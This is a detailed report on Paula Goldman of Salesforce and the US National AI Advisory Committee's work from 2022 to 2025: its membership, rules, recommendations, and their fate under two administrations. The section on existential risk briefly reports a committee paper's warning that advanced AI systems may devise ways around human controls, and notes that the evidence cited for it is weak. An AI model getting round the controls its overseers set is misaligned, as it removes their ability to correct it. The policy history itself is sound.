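# Paula Goldman of Salesforce on the US National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 to 2025

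## What was the National AI Advisory Committee, and why was a Salesforce executive on it?

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that Congress created to advise the President and the White House on artificial intelligence. Paula Goldman, an executive at the business software company Salesforce, was one of its first 27 members and served from April 2022 to April 2025. During those three years, OpenAI released ChatGPT, President Biden issued his 2023 executive order on AI, and the administration changed. The committee gave its advice as a body, so it can be hard to tell what any single member thought or did.

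Salesforce hired Goldman in December 2018 as its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, to lead a new Office of Ethical and Humane Use. The task, as Salesforce (2018) put it, was to "develop a strategic framework for the ethical and humane use of technology" across the company. Goldman started in January 2019 and reported to the Chief Equality Officer, Tony Prophet. A more recent company biography, Salesforce's *Paula Goldman, EVP, Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*, adds the title of executive vice president of product and emphasizes AI and data. Both descriptions cover how Salesforce makes and deploys technology, but neither gives an example of a product the office stopped or a customer it turned away, so they show what the office works on more clearly than what powers it has.

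Goldman came from Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and had led its Tech and Society Solutions Lab. Salesforce described that work as helping companies build ethical technology. Before the lab, Goldman ran the firm's impact investing, which seeks a social benefit alongside a financial return. Goldman had also served on the Salesforce office's advisory council before joining the company.

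### What Congress set up

The committee originated in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. The Act set up a program to support AI research, prepare workers for AI and coordinate the efforts of civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence agencies. Its section on the committee, now in the US Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021), gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to appoint members. Before establishing the committee, the Secretary had to consult the White House science office, the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence.

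Congress listed thirteen subjects for advice. Five concern the running of the Initiative: its progress, its management, the balance of its funding, its strategic plan and whether it needs updating. The rest are broader and include American competitiveness, the state of the science ("including progress toward artificial general intelligence"), the effect of AI on jobs, cooperation with allies, and who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law. Congress wrote the list nearly two years before ChatGPT came out and did not include generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content, but the committee took the subject up anyway. Congress also wanted a separate subcommittee on AI in law enforcement. Its members, who did not include Goldman, took their seats in April 2023.

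Under its founding charter, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, the committee was to function "solely as an advisory body". Its formal reports went through the Secretary of Commerce to the President and to ten committees of Congress. The statute did not require the President to answer or follow its recommendations.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, administered the committee on a small budget. The first charter, signed in September 2021, estimated costs of about $300,000 a year plus one and a half staff positions. The renewed charter, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), raised the estimate to $750,000 and two positions.

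### From 487 nominations to 27 members

The Commerce Department opened the search on September 8, 2021, with a deadline of October 25. It asked for a letter naming the field in which the candidate was eminent (Federal Register, *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, 2021). In its Year 1 report, NAIAC (2023) counted 487 nominations submitted on time. The same call covered the law enforcement subcommittee, so the number of people competing for a seat on the main committee was probably not exactly 487.

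The selected nominees then went through security and conflict-of-interest reviews, submitted financial disclosure statements, and certified that they were neither registered lobbyists nor foreign agents. The vetting took until the following spring. Congress had asked for a first report within a year of the Act, by January 1, 2022, but the committee still had no members on that date.

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2022) announced the committee's 27 members on April 14, 2022. Their terms were three years, and the Secretary could renew them once. Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, became chair, and James Manyika of Google became vice chair. Don Graves, the Deputy Secretary of Commerce, predicted that the committee's recommendations would be "building blocks for U.S. AI policy for decades to come". The committee first met on May 4, in a session the public could watch by webcast.

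Sorted by employer, the list that the U.S. Department of Commerce published comes out like this:

| Employer | Seats | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Credo AI, DataRobot, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Parity, Salesforce, SAS Institute, Workday |
| Universities | 7 | Brooklyn Law School, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Ohio State, Rice, Stanford, University of California, San Diego |
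| Nonprofits | 6 | AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust, Data & Society, EqualAI, Markle Foundation, Special Competitive Studies Project |
| Trade association | 1 | BSA: The Software Alliance |
| Unions | 1 | Technology Institute at the AFL-CIO |

Companies held 12 of the 27 seats. Adding BSA, which represents software companies, brings the total to 13, one short of a majority. The 13 would not necessarily agree, since companies that train AI models, sell chips or sell tools for governing AI can want quite different things from Washington. Still, organized labor had one seat. The statute also names federal laboratories and disability rights organizations as sources of members, but no listed member came from either.

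Four committee members added a joint statement to the Year 1 report, arguing that the United States should put "civil and human rights over corporate concerns". They were Janet Haven of Data & Society, Liz O'Sullivan (then of the AI risk company Vera), Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO and the law professor Frank Pasquale. They also wrote that members held a range of views on how to govern AI and that the public deserved to see the differences.

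The statute calls for members from "companies across diverse sectors", which explains why companies had seats on the committee but not why Goldman of Salesforce got one. Commerce said the public had nominated the members, but its announcement named no nominators and gave no reasons for individual choices. Four of the members from companies had jobs in ethics or trust: Goldman, Christina Montgomery (IBM's Chief Privacy and Trust Officer), Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot's Global AI Ethicist) and Reggie Townsend (head of data ethics at SAS). The committee had a mandate on trustworthy AI, so people who worked on it inside companies were obviously useful. This may explain Goldman's appointment, but it is an inference from the members' biographies, and no official gave it as the reason.

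Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation resigned from the committee in October 2022 to take a job at the Commerce Department, leaving 26 members. Two more left in early 2024, and Commerce added four that September, according to the committee's web page, *National AI Advisory Committee*. Goldman served the full term. As of July 2026, NIST still invited nominations on its *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page but listed no upcoming meetings there.

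### How a document came about

Small working groups of members did most of the drafting, gathering evidence and preparing papers for the full committee to debate. MeriTalk reported that Vogel announced five groups at the first meeting and that each member would serve on two. The committee changed the groups as its priorities shifted. After the first report, NIST listed nine focus areas, including generative AI, and by late 2024 the committee's web page again listed five groups.

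Working groups drew their evidence from reading, private briefings, and experts who spoke to the committee in public. The second meeting, in October 2022, had five panels, on topics from trustworthy AI to the workforce. On March 5, 2024, NAIAC (2024) devoted a morning to AI safety, with a panel on what to test for and time for members to question the speakers. Anyone could also submit written comments. The committee had received 51 by March 2023, some from groups with a clear stake in the outcome, such as the Copyright Alliance.

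The draft then went to an open meeting, which NIST announced in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. For example, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2023) announced a one-hour web conference that December for working group updates and debate on draft findings and recommendations. A NIST employee, the Designated Federal Officer, had to approve the agenda and attend, and could end the meeting. At a meeting in February 2024, the committee heard updates from the working groups, debated and voted on draft recommendations from the law enforcement subcommittee, and left time at the end for questions from the public (NAIAC, 2024).

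To act, the committee needed a quorum of half its members, or a simple majority if it had an odd number of members. With 26 members, the quorum was 13. Under the charter, the full committee had to debate and adopt a subgroup's advice before it could go to the President, the Secretary or NIST.

The committee held four meetings between May 2022 and April 2023, though its charter called for two a year. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024) reports that it met in public nearly every month in its second year. Its twenty-second meeting was on September 4, 2024.

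Besides recommendations, the committee published what it called non-decisional documents, which explain or report without making a formal recommendation. The two are easy to confuse because they can look alike, and in one case they share a title. In October 2023, four members of a working group published *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for applying NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk in a way that protects people's rights. The paper states at the top that its opinions are not those of the full committee. The committee's own position is in a recommendation of the same name, issued that same month.

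NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) archive files the Year 1 report under non-decisional documents, although the report contains 24 recommended actions and the committee presented it as the consensus of the full committee. In the same report, the committee cautioned that the text did not necessarily give the complete opinion of each member "or their organizations". A committee document is therefore weak evidence of what Goldman believed, and even weaker evidence of what Salesforce did.

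### The rules for members with an employer

Members served without pay, though the government could cover their travel. A federal advisory committee can include both representatives, who speak for a particular interest such as an industry, and special government employees, who serve the government part-time or temporarily. The government appoints special government employees for their own expertise, and they must obey federal conflict-of-interest law. Goldman and the other members of the first committee were special government employees. According to the Year 1 report, Commerce chose them "in their individual capacity", so the seat formally belonged to Goldman, not Salesforce.

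That status required members to disclose their finances, and the 2024 charter specifies ethics training and a yearly disclosure form, which is confidential. Registered lobbyists could not serve in an individual capacity, but a company that employed lobbyists could still have another of its executives appointed.

The most restrictive rule concerned recusal. Members could not take part in a federal matter in which they, their spouse, their minor child or their employer had a financial interest. If the committee had taken up a particular government contract that Salesforce hoped to win, Goldman would have had to stay out of both the discussion and the vote. The rule also covered what ethics lawyers call matters of general applicability, such as a policy that affects a whole industry, if the member had a financial interest in them. In either case, an exception or an official waiver could let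 the member take part. Recusals did not stall the committee's business, because the quorum rule counted only members without a conflict.

It is hard to judge how often this happened, because the Year 1 report's account of the ethics rules names no member who stepped aside and mentions no waiver. The rules deal with financial interests. They don't require members to set aside the perspective they gained at a software company, which would have been odd, since Congress wanted people from companies for their knowledge.

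When Goldman or other members mentioned the committee while speaking for themselves, they had to add that the views were their own and not those of the committee, NIST or a list of other federal bodies.

Neither Salesforce nor Goldman seems to have made a public statement about her appointment, and Commerce's announcement quotes none of the appointees. The closest thing to one is a later post in which Salesforce wrote that its "team members have been partnering with NIST" through the committee and through NIST's work on AI risk. That wording makes the seat sound like a company partnership, which it was not under the charter.

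## What did the committee recommend, and what became of its advice?

The committee sent President Biden its first report in May 2023, a year after its first meeting. NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) contains 24 recommended actions, grouped under 14 objectives and four themes. Most concern who leads the federal government's own AI work, how many staff they have and what guidance they follow. The report does not recommend any new law regulating the companies that build AI.

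| Theme | Objectives | Actions | Example of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | Fund NIST's work on AI |
| Research and development | 3 | 3 | Create an observatory to measure progress in AI |
| Workforce and opportunity | 2 | 6 | Train a new generation of civil servants with AI skills |
| International cooperation | 4 | 5 | Promote NIST's risk framework abroad |

### The main proposals of 2023

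The report opens with the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guidance of January 2023 on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. The committee wanted the President to order at least three agencies to use the framework and report within a year on what they learned. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, or another suitable body would then review the results and look for ways to extend the framework to more of the government.

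The committee preferred to encourage companies through training, shared good practice, procurement policies and conditions on federal funding. OMB could, for example, guide agencies to make sure their contractors had adopted the framework or a similar one. That would have made voluntary guidance almost a requirement for anyone selling AI to the government.

The committee also thought the White House had too few people working on AI. The National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates AI work across agencies, had lacked a director since August 2022. For most of its existence, it had the equivalent of three full-time staff, all on loan. NAIAC asked for at least six permanent employees and a new post, the Chief Responsible AI Officer. This official would work at OMB or the Initiative Office, implement the government's principles for trustworthy AI across agencies, and combine the agencies'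 separate efforts into one strategy.

A separate action called for a senior official in charge of AI at every agency. The two are easy to confuse because the report suggests the title "Chief AI Officer" for the agency post. The committee based this recommendation partly on the agencies' poor compliance with earlier orders. Of 40 major agencies, 36 had not published the plan for regulating AI that a 2019 order required. Of 23 large agencies known to use AI in 2020, 13 had not published an inventory of their uses. These figures came from research by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, who was also a member of the committee.

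The committee wanted an Emerging Technology Council above the agencies, perhaps chaired by the Vice President and with cabinet secretaries as members. The council would treat civil rights, the economy and national security as equal concerns and settle questions that fell between existing White House offices. In a footnote, the committee listed four earlier versions of the idea, starting with the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI and ending with a November 2022 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project. Yll Bajraktari, a committee member, had been the commission's executive director and was running the project.

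The fourth big proposal was a national AI research resource, which would provide shared computing power and data to students, nonprofits, startups and others who could not afford their own. A federal task force had finished a detailed plan in January 2023, and the committee urged the White House to work with Congress to carry it out. The committee also warned against concentrating more power in industry while building a "national AI cloud". The warning is notable because the committee had members from Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell cloud computing.

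Among its smaller recommendations, the committee proposed a digital service academy, modeled on the military academies, with a first class of about 500 students who would owe the government five years of work. It also supported at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department to investigate discrimination by algorithms.

### What four members found missing

Four members, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, added a joint statement to the report. They welcomed many of the recommendations as useful for immediate needs but objected that the committee's work had no foundation in people's rights. Haven's institute, Data & Society, republished the statement as *Member Perspective*.

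They had wanted to build on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles that the White House science office published in October 2022. The report mentions the Blueprint, which they called "insufficient". They wanted Congress to pass laws, starting with basic data privacy. They also wanted audits in the public interest and assessments of an AI system's impact, with a way to remedy any harm these uncovered. They listed subjects the committee had neglected: AI in criminal justice; protection for workers when employers use algorithms to hire, monitor and fire them; and the spread of humanlike AI systems into areas such as care work and education.

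The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington nonprofit, had asked for much the same before the report came out. In March 2023, its *CAIDP Statement* (2023) urged the committee to recommend legislation to turn the Blueprint into law. The nonprofit also asked for a chance to comment on the draft report, and repeated an earlier complaint that the committee had decided to hire a private contractor to write its recommendations.

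In October 2023, the full committee moved closer to the four's position. According to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), it recommended that agencies make sure AI cannot violate civil rights, define what algorithmic discrimination looks like in their own fields, and acquire the technical skill to act against it. This was still advice about how agencies should use NIST's framework, whereas the four had also asked for new laws.

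### Three safety proposals

In the last three months of 2023, the committee turned to safety. It proposed a response team, a system for reporting harmful events, and more support for a new institute at NIST. It also made a recommendation on generative AI systems other than the most advanced ones.

NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (October 2023) proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team. The team would catalog incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models and recommend fixes. Examples of the problems it would handle ranged from circulating fake videos to systems that leak users' information. It would also study slower dangers, such as AI's effect on the stability of financial markets. Its remit would cover commercial, civilian government and military systems, so some of its work would be classified. Its six core activities also included training federal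 employees, supporting research and working with foreign partners.

Commerce would be the lead sponsor, with help from departments such as Defense or Energy. The committee wanted to place the team in a federally funded research and development center, which does long-term work for the government without being an ordinary agency. It modeled this arrangement on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up at the Software Engineering Institute in the 1980s. That team had basic capabilities within several months.

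*Back to the future* (2023), an opinion article in The Hill, had used both the name and the historical model three months earlier, and the committee listed it as further reading. The committee gave the idea official standing and more detail. By its Year Two report in May 2024, the committee could not point to any government action creating the team.

In November, NAIAC proposed a pilot system through which developers, deployers and users could report harmful events after an AI system had gone into use. (Developers build models or systems, and deployers put them to use with customers, staff or the public.) NAIAC reasoned that nobody understood the emerging risks of advanced models well, which made the models hard to regulate sensibly. The hard part of any such system is getting companies to report. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* argues for a similar system on the grounds that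 private companies hold most of the information about how their models perform after release, and that voluntary commitments are not enough to close this information gap. Members of Congress have put incident reporting into bills, but Congress had not passed one as of 2025.

NAIAC's third proposal, *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (December 2023), was about a body that NIST had launched the month before to develop ways of measuring and testing AI systems. The committee's main concern was funding. It argued that the institute needed its own full-time researchers and computing resources, because volunteers from companies and universities should not be the only ones leading sensitive work. For comparison, it cited Britain's initial £100 million for its own safety institute and the roughly $100 million budget of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research.

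The committee also suggested many jobs for the institute, including setting standards for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), developing ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and creating a "safe harbor" in which companies could share information about failures. It also suggested a group of experts to monitor advances in AI, similar to the observatory it had proposed in May.

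### The argument over existential risk

NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk*, published in October 2023, contains what are probably the committee's two best-known sentences on AI risk. In them, the committee says that arguments about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, should not detract from dealing with the risks AI already poses or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society".

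This is a statement about priorities, not an estimate of how likely such a disaster is or a denial of the danger. Five months earlier, the committee had called for research into new forms of harm "including existential risks", and the October plan for a response team covered biological, chemical and nuclear threats. But both sentences are warnings about paying too much attention to existential risk, not too little, so people who thought the danger urgent had reason to be disappointed.

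A longer paper of the same month, NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), reports what the committee heard at a public hearing on August 3. The speakers were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. The paper covers misuse, job losses and growing inequality, and catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act in ways their developers do not understand. It notes that experts disagree about which risks are real, how soon they might arrive and how likely they are.

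The paper's evidence is uneven. The paper warns that advanced AI systems may devise ways around human controls, but the news article it cites is about researchers who broke the safety controls of chatbots. Their success is weak evidence that an AI system could get around its own controls.

The remedies listed in the paper include third-party verification, registration and licensing of certain AI systems, "kill switches" for rogue systems, and making some of the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. These are much stronger measures than anything in the Year 1 report. But the committee attributed them to experts, and NIST files the paper among the non-decisional documents, so licensing was not a committee recommendation.

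Thomas Larsen, head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, submitted a comment to the committee on October 18, 2023, the day before a public meeting. Larsen (2023) wanted companies to obtain a license before developing or deploying a new frontier model. He also asked for a federal regulator that could pause dangerous projects in an emergency and a registry of advanced AI chips. He argued that voluntary standards would fail because companies have a financial incentive to keep building larger systems even when the risks are severe. According to the Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), the comment was inspired partly by the mention of artificial general intelligence in the committee's mandate.

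Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement*, also told the committee that he expected direct threats to democracy and national security from the misuse of AI within one to three years. He accepted that the economic benefits of AI could be enormous if people managed the risks.

Little of this pressure came in writing. NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* lists only Larsen's written comment for the October meeting, and NIST recorded none for the September 12 meeting. The committee did not take up licensing, the chip registry or the power to pause projects in its 2023 recommendations.

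### Did the White House follow the committee's advice?

President Biden signed the 2023 executive order on October 30, five months after the Year 1 report. In its Year Two report, under the heading "Adoptions to Date", NAIAC paired nine pieces of its work with actions by the administration, nearly all of them clauses of the order. The fit varies a good deal, as six of the nine show:

| What the committee advised | What it matched in the order | How close they are |
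|---|---|---|
| A senior AI official at every agency | A Chief AI Officer at each agency | Very close, down to the title and main duties |
| An Emerging Technology Council | A White House AI Council | Similar function, but limited to AI |
| A framework pilot in at least three agencies, with reports within a year | Calls for several agencies to adopt the framework | Same framework, but the cited text mentions no pilot |
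| The task force's plan for a research resource | A pilot of that resource | Close, though the plan was the task force's |
| Easier immigration for technical talent | A review of visa routes for AI experts | Same aim, with the details left to Homeland Security |
| A digital service academy and other training | Priorities and faster hiring for AI talent | Loose; the cited text mentions no academy |

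The agency AI officers are the best evidence that the committee influenced policy. The committee asked for an executive order requiring them, and the president later issued one. Both the recommendation and the order make the officers responsible for promoting AI in their agency and managing its risks. But some agencies already had an official for responsible AI, as the committee acknowledged in its Year 1 report, so the White House could have taken the idea from them.

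The committee was seldom the only source for the other items. Several groups had proposed a technology council since 2021, and the research resource already had a complete federal plan. Officials drafting the order could have relied on any of these, and they could also have found a reason to go ahead in the committee's report. The order of events allows for influence but doesn't prove it. A draft of the order containing the committee's language, or an account by someone who worked on the order, would be better evidence, but the Year Two report includes neither.

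Oddly, the committee matched the order's passages on equity, civil rights and workers with the statement by Haven, O'Sullivan, Ballantyne and Pasquale, which it had never adopted as advice. The four had written it because they thought the committee's recommendations did not go far enough.

The claim about the safety institute is weaker still. In the Year Two report, NAIAC summarized its December recommendation as a call to "implement" an institute inside NIST, and added a note that the White House had now done so. But NIST had already launched the institute in November. In the December text, the committee described the institute as already bringing partners together, and asked that it get funding and a leading role in research. The recommendation can't have caused the launch, though members may have supported the idea in private beforehand. The note does not address whether the institute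 got the money and staff, which is the test of the December advice.

The committee's work still had some use. When a panel of companies, academics, unions and nonprofits agrees on a proposal, it gives officials some political cover, even if the idea is old. NAIAC also reported that a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, cited its work as a foundation.

### After January 2025

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. All the clauses on the committee's list lost their force, but some of the work they covered continued under other authority.

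In April 2025, OMB replaced the Biden administration's guidance with a new memorandum, M-25-21, which still required agencies to have a chief AI officer. The committee had wanted these officers both to promote AI and to oversee its risks. The White House now described them as advocates for AI within their agencies, which puts more emphasis on promotion than on oversight.

The research resource also continued after the order ended. The National Science Foundation had started the pilot in January 2024, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported turning it into a lasting operation. Congress had created the task force behind the project in the same 2020 Act that created the committee, so the project was never Biden's alone.

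The safety institute stayed within NIST, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the main government contact for companies that want to test their AI systems. Its funding remained unsettled. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded "CAISI+" and asks the administration and Congress to fund it, much the same request the committee made in December 2023.

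NIST's risk framework, the starting point for much of the committee's advice, is still in use. The 2025 Action Plan called for NIST to revise it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That conflicts with the committee's view of the framework as a tool for dealing with bias and other social harms.

Committee members had begun to prepare for a change of government before the 2024 election. The agenda in NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) Hybrid Meeting, October 10, 2024* (2024) included a draft transition report. On January 21, 2025, the day after the inauguration, NIST compiled a list of the committee's published work, which does not include a transition report.

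The original members' terms ended in April 2025, but the four who had joined in September 2024 had terms running to September 2027. The four were Aneesh Chopra of Arcadia, Christopher Howard of Arizona State University, Angie Cooper of the nonprofit Heartland Forward, and Beth Cobert, a former president of the Markle Foundation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024). Unless the Secretary of Commerce renewed some of the others, only those four remained on the committee.

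The committee appears to have been idle since then, with no meetings on NIST's schedule. NIST is looking for new members and has told candidates that they may have to advise on topics from the AI Action Plan, including innovation and infrastructure.

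## What did Goldman do on the committee?

Goldman belonged to at least four working groups over three years and chaired the one on generative AI. The committee rarely credited ideas to individual members, so the evidence of what Goldman did comes mainly from membership lists, acknowledgments and the minutes of a February 2024 meeting.

| Period | Working group | Goldman's role | Others in charge |
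|---|---|---|---|
| First year, to May 2023 | Leadership in Trustworthy AI | Member | Victoria Espinel, chair |
| First year, to May 2023 | U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness | Member | Yll Bajraktari, chair |
| By August 2023 | Generative and NextGen AI: Safety and Assurance | Chair | David Danks, vice chair |
| By February 2024 | Safety, Trust, and Rights | Member | Janet Haven, Daniel Ho and Christina Montgomery, chairs |

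### Two groups in the first year

Goldman belonged to both the trustworthy AI group and the competitiveness group. NAIAC's Year 1 report listed eleven members of the first and nine of the second. Apart from the committee's chair and vice chair, who sat on every group, only Goldman, Espinel and Ho belonged to both. The trustworthy AI group looked at how to assess and govern AI systems in government and business. The competitiveness group examined how the White House's AI office worked, how agencies coordinated their AI activities, and whether existing laws kept the government from leading on AI.

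These two remits cover much of what the committee recommended in its May 2023 report, including wider use of NIST's risk framework and more staff for the White House, so Goldman probably helped shape that part. But it was a consensus report, and no single recommendation can be traced to Goldman.

### The generative AI group and its FAQs

The Generative AI Working Group grew out of the new focus areas that NIST listed after the Year 1 report. Goldman's official biographies say she chaired the group, and the first page of NAIAC's *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023) lists her as chair and Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy at the University of California, San Diego, as vice chair.

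The FAQs reflect the group's understanding as of August 28, 2023, so Goldman had probably taken the post by then. Minutes from that year might give the exact date, but NIST's *Archived Information* (2025), a list of the committee's published work, includes no minutes. NIST directs requests for them to the committee's staff.

The other four members were Jack Clark of Anthropic, Ashley Llorens of Microsoft Research, Haniyeh Mahmoudian of DataRobot and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services. Including Goldman, five of the six members worked for companies. They knew the technology firsthand, but their employers had a stake in how the government understood it. The four committee members who had criticized the Year 1 report for neglecting rights were in a separate group, where Haven and colleagues wrote their proposal on NIST's framework. However, Goldman's group thanked one of those four,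 Liz O'Sullivan, in its acknowledgments.

The FAQs are a primer in 26 questions and answers. The group adopted Stanford's definition of a foundation model as one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. An older, specialized model might only predict which customers a business will lose, whereas a single language model can summarize, translate and answer questions. Developers usually first train a foundation model on huge amounts of mostly unlabeled text or images, so that it learns to predict the next piece of a sequence from what came before. Then they train it further on data for particular tasks.

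Much of the section on risks covers familiar problems, such as confident false answers, bias, leaks of private data and disinformation. The group also discussed accountability, which can be hard to assign when one company trains a model, another modifies it and a third builds an application with it. It separated the risks of the model and its training data from those of a particular application. For example, a chatbot and a tool for making marketing images can use the same model but need different safeguards.

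The group wrote that existing laws do not exempt AI. Civil rights law still applies when an employer or lender uses a model to make decisions, and privacy law still protects health and school records. But companies attached so many disclaimers and limits on use to their models that it was hard to tell which rules had any real effect on them.

The group laid out the disagreement over existential risk but took no side on how likely a catastrophe was, how soon it might come or how much effort to spend on it compared with present harms. Two months later the full committee took a position on at least the last of these questions when it warned against letting existential risk crowd out other concerns.

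Some of the FAQ answers are sympathetic to developers. The group called companies' wish to protect their intellectual property "a reasonable concern", given how much it cost to build the models. It also wrote that it was "currently unknown" exactly how developers reduced toxic content in their training data, which is odd for a group with members from Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The group may have meant that the public did not know, and members may not have been free to share what their employers did.

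The sourcing is also rough. A footnote on artificial general intelligence cites Wikipedia, and one on toxic content links to a Google Calendar page. The paper was still useful as a quick introduction in the summer of 2023, but it is a poor source for technical claims.

The best evidence of Goldman's own work is in the paper's acknowledgments. The group thanked two people for research and support, both supervised by Goldman, and named no helpers for any other member. This suggests that Goldman organized a good part of the work, but it doesn't show who wrote which answer. The paper is non-decisional.

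### Generative AI away from the frontier

The committee gave its main formal advice on generative AI in October 2023. NAIAC's *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (2023) covers off-frontier systems, the committee's term for generative AI systems that are not among the most advanced of their day. The subject and date suggest that it came from Goldman's group, but the paper lists no working group or authors. Goldman may have led the drafting, or the idea may have come from Danks, Clark or someone outside the group.

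The committee started from a gap in the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made to the White House that summer. The commitments covered only "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which left out the models people were already using and any weaker ones companies might release later.

The committee saw three kinds of risk in these more widely available systems. People could use them to get dangerous information, such as how to develop a chemical weapon or a new computer virus. People could also extract private information, such as someone's home address or a company's trade secrets. And the systems could produce harmful content very quickly, either because someone wanted disinformation or because the system made things up. The committee stressed that the size of these risks was "largely unknown", and took no position on whether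 AI itself might threaten humanity.

How to find out more depends on who controls the system. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, the company may already have red-teamed it and audited it for bias. But companies mostly kept the results to themselves, so officials could not learn from them.

Anyone can access an open-source model, but it is not clear what to test. Users can modify the model and may remove its guardrails, so test results from the original release may not apply to the versions in circulation. There was also a shortage of testers. Companies had the most experience of attacking their own models but faced legal and technical obstacles to working with open-source ones. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies could use open-source models more easily but often lacked the experience to design good tests.

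The committee thought open models could help individuals and small companies that could not afford to build their own, and it did not argue for restricting them. Open-source software has also tended to be more transparent than proprietary software, although the committee noted, citing Percy Liang of Stanford, that generative AI might be an exception. Liang had spoken at the committee's August 3 briefing on open-source generative AI.

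The paper makes two recommendations. For systems that companies control, the administration should encourage those companies to extend their voluntary commitments, especially those on independent testing and information sharing, to off-frontier systems according to risk. For systems anyone can download, NIST should work with universities, civil society and industry to build test environments, measurement methods and tools. The committee deliberately left the scope of those tests open so that they could change with the risks and the public could have a say.

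In a footnote, the committee acknowledged that there is no clear line between frontier models and the rest. One developer may want the most training data, and another the smallest model that does the job. This is a problem for commitments that cover only frontier models, because a company can decide for itself whether its new model is one. The first recommendation would have made the distinction matter less, since companies would look at a system's risks instead of how advanced it is, although they would still be judging their own products.

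The bigger weakness is that the first remedy was voluntary. The committee found that companies weren't sharing their test results, and proposed that the government encourage them to do so. It did not suggest what to do if they declined. In the committee's defense, few people outside the companies knew how serious the risks were in 2023, and it wanted better evidence before anyone decided where to regulate. But that makes the case for regulation depend on information from the companies that would be regulated.

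It is unclear whether anyone in government acted on the paper. In its Year Two report, NAIAC did not link the paper to any action by the administration, and it misstated the first recommendation. Its summary describes companies that use open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) assessing systems "with more constrained access". The original recommendation was about companies that control access to their own systems, so the October text is the better one to cite.

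AI has advanced so quickly since 2023 that a system behind the frontier can now be far more capable than that year's best models. The committee was right that such systems deserved attention. But pledges by developers would do little about open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. The shared test environments would be more useful for these models, provided they could handle both modified versions and the originals.

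### The meeting of February 22, 2024

By early 2024 the committee had reorganized again and no longer had a group just for generative AI. As of January 2025, its web page listed all five of Goldman's former colleagues from that group under AI Futures. Goldman had moved to the group on safety, trust and rights as an ordinary member. Llorens sat on both groups. The other members of Goldman's new group were Haven, Ho, Montgomery of IBM and O'Sullivan, two of whom had criticized the Year 1 report. The committee gave no reason for the change.

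NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for February 22 list Goldman as attending virtually. The committee held four roll-call votes that day, all on proposals from its law enforcement subcommittee. One was on a roadmap for the subcommittee's work, and the other three were on recommendations to make federal law enforcement agencies more open about their use of AI, for example by narrowing the exceptions that let them leave tools out of their public inventories.

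The minutes mark Goldman "Not present" for all four votes. Everyone else on the attendance list voted at least once. Goldman probably joined later, since the votes came before the panels, but the minutes could also record a bad connection this way, because the totals combine "Not present" with "no response". The committee also applied the label loosely, marking Sayan Chakraborty of Workday "Not present" for all four votes although his term had ended in January.

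Goldman's absence did not change the results, because nobody voted against any of the proposals. It should not be read as an abstention or a protest, and it was not a recusal, since the minutes record those separately. Llorens recused himself from the vote on commercial products, and Ayanna Howard of Ohio State recused herself from the vote on sensitive law enforcement uses. The minutes give no reasons for either recusal.

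Later in the meeting, Goldman moderated a panel on data transparency organized by the safety, trust and rights group. The panel discussed what minimum standards there should be for disclosing information about the data behind an AI model. According to the minutes, Goldman thanked the speakers and invited the members to ask questions. The minutes attribute the questions that followed only to "members", so they don't record her opinion on the subject.

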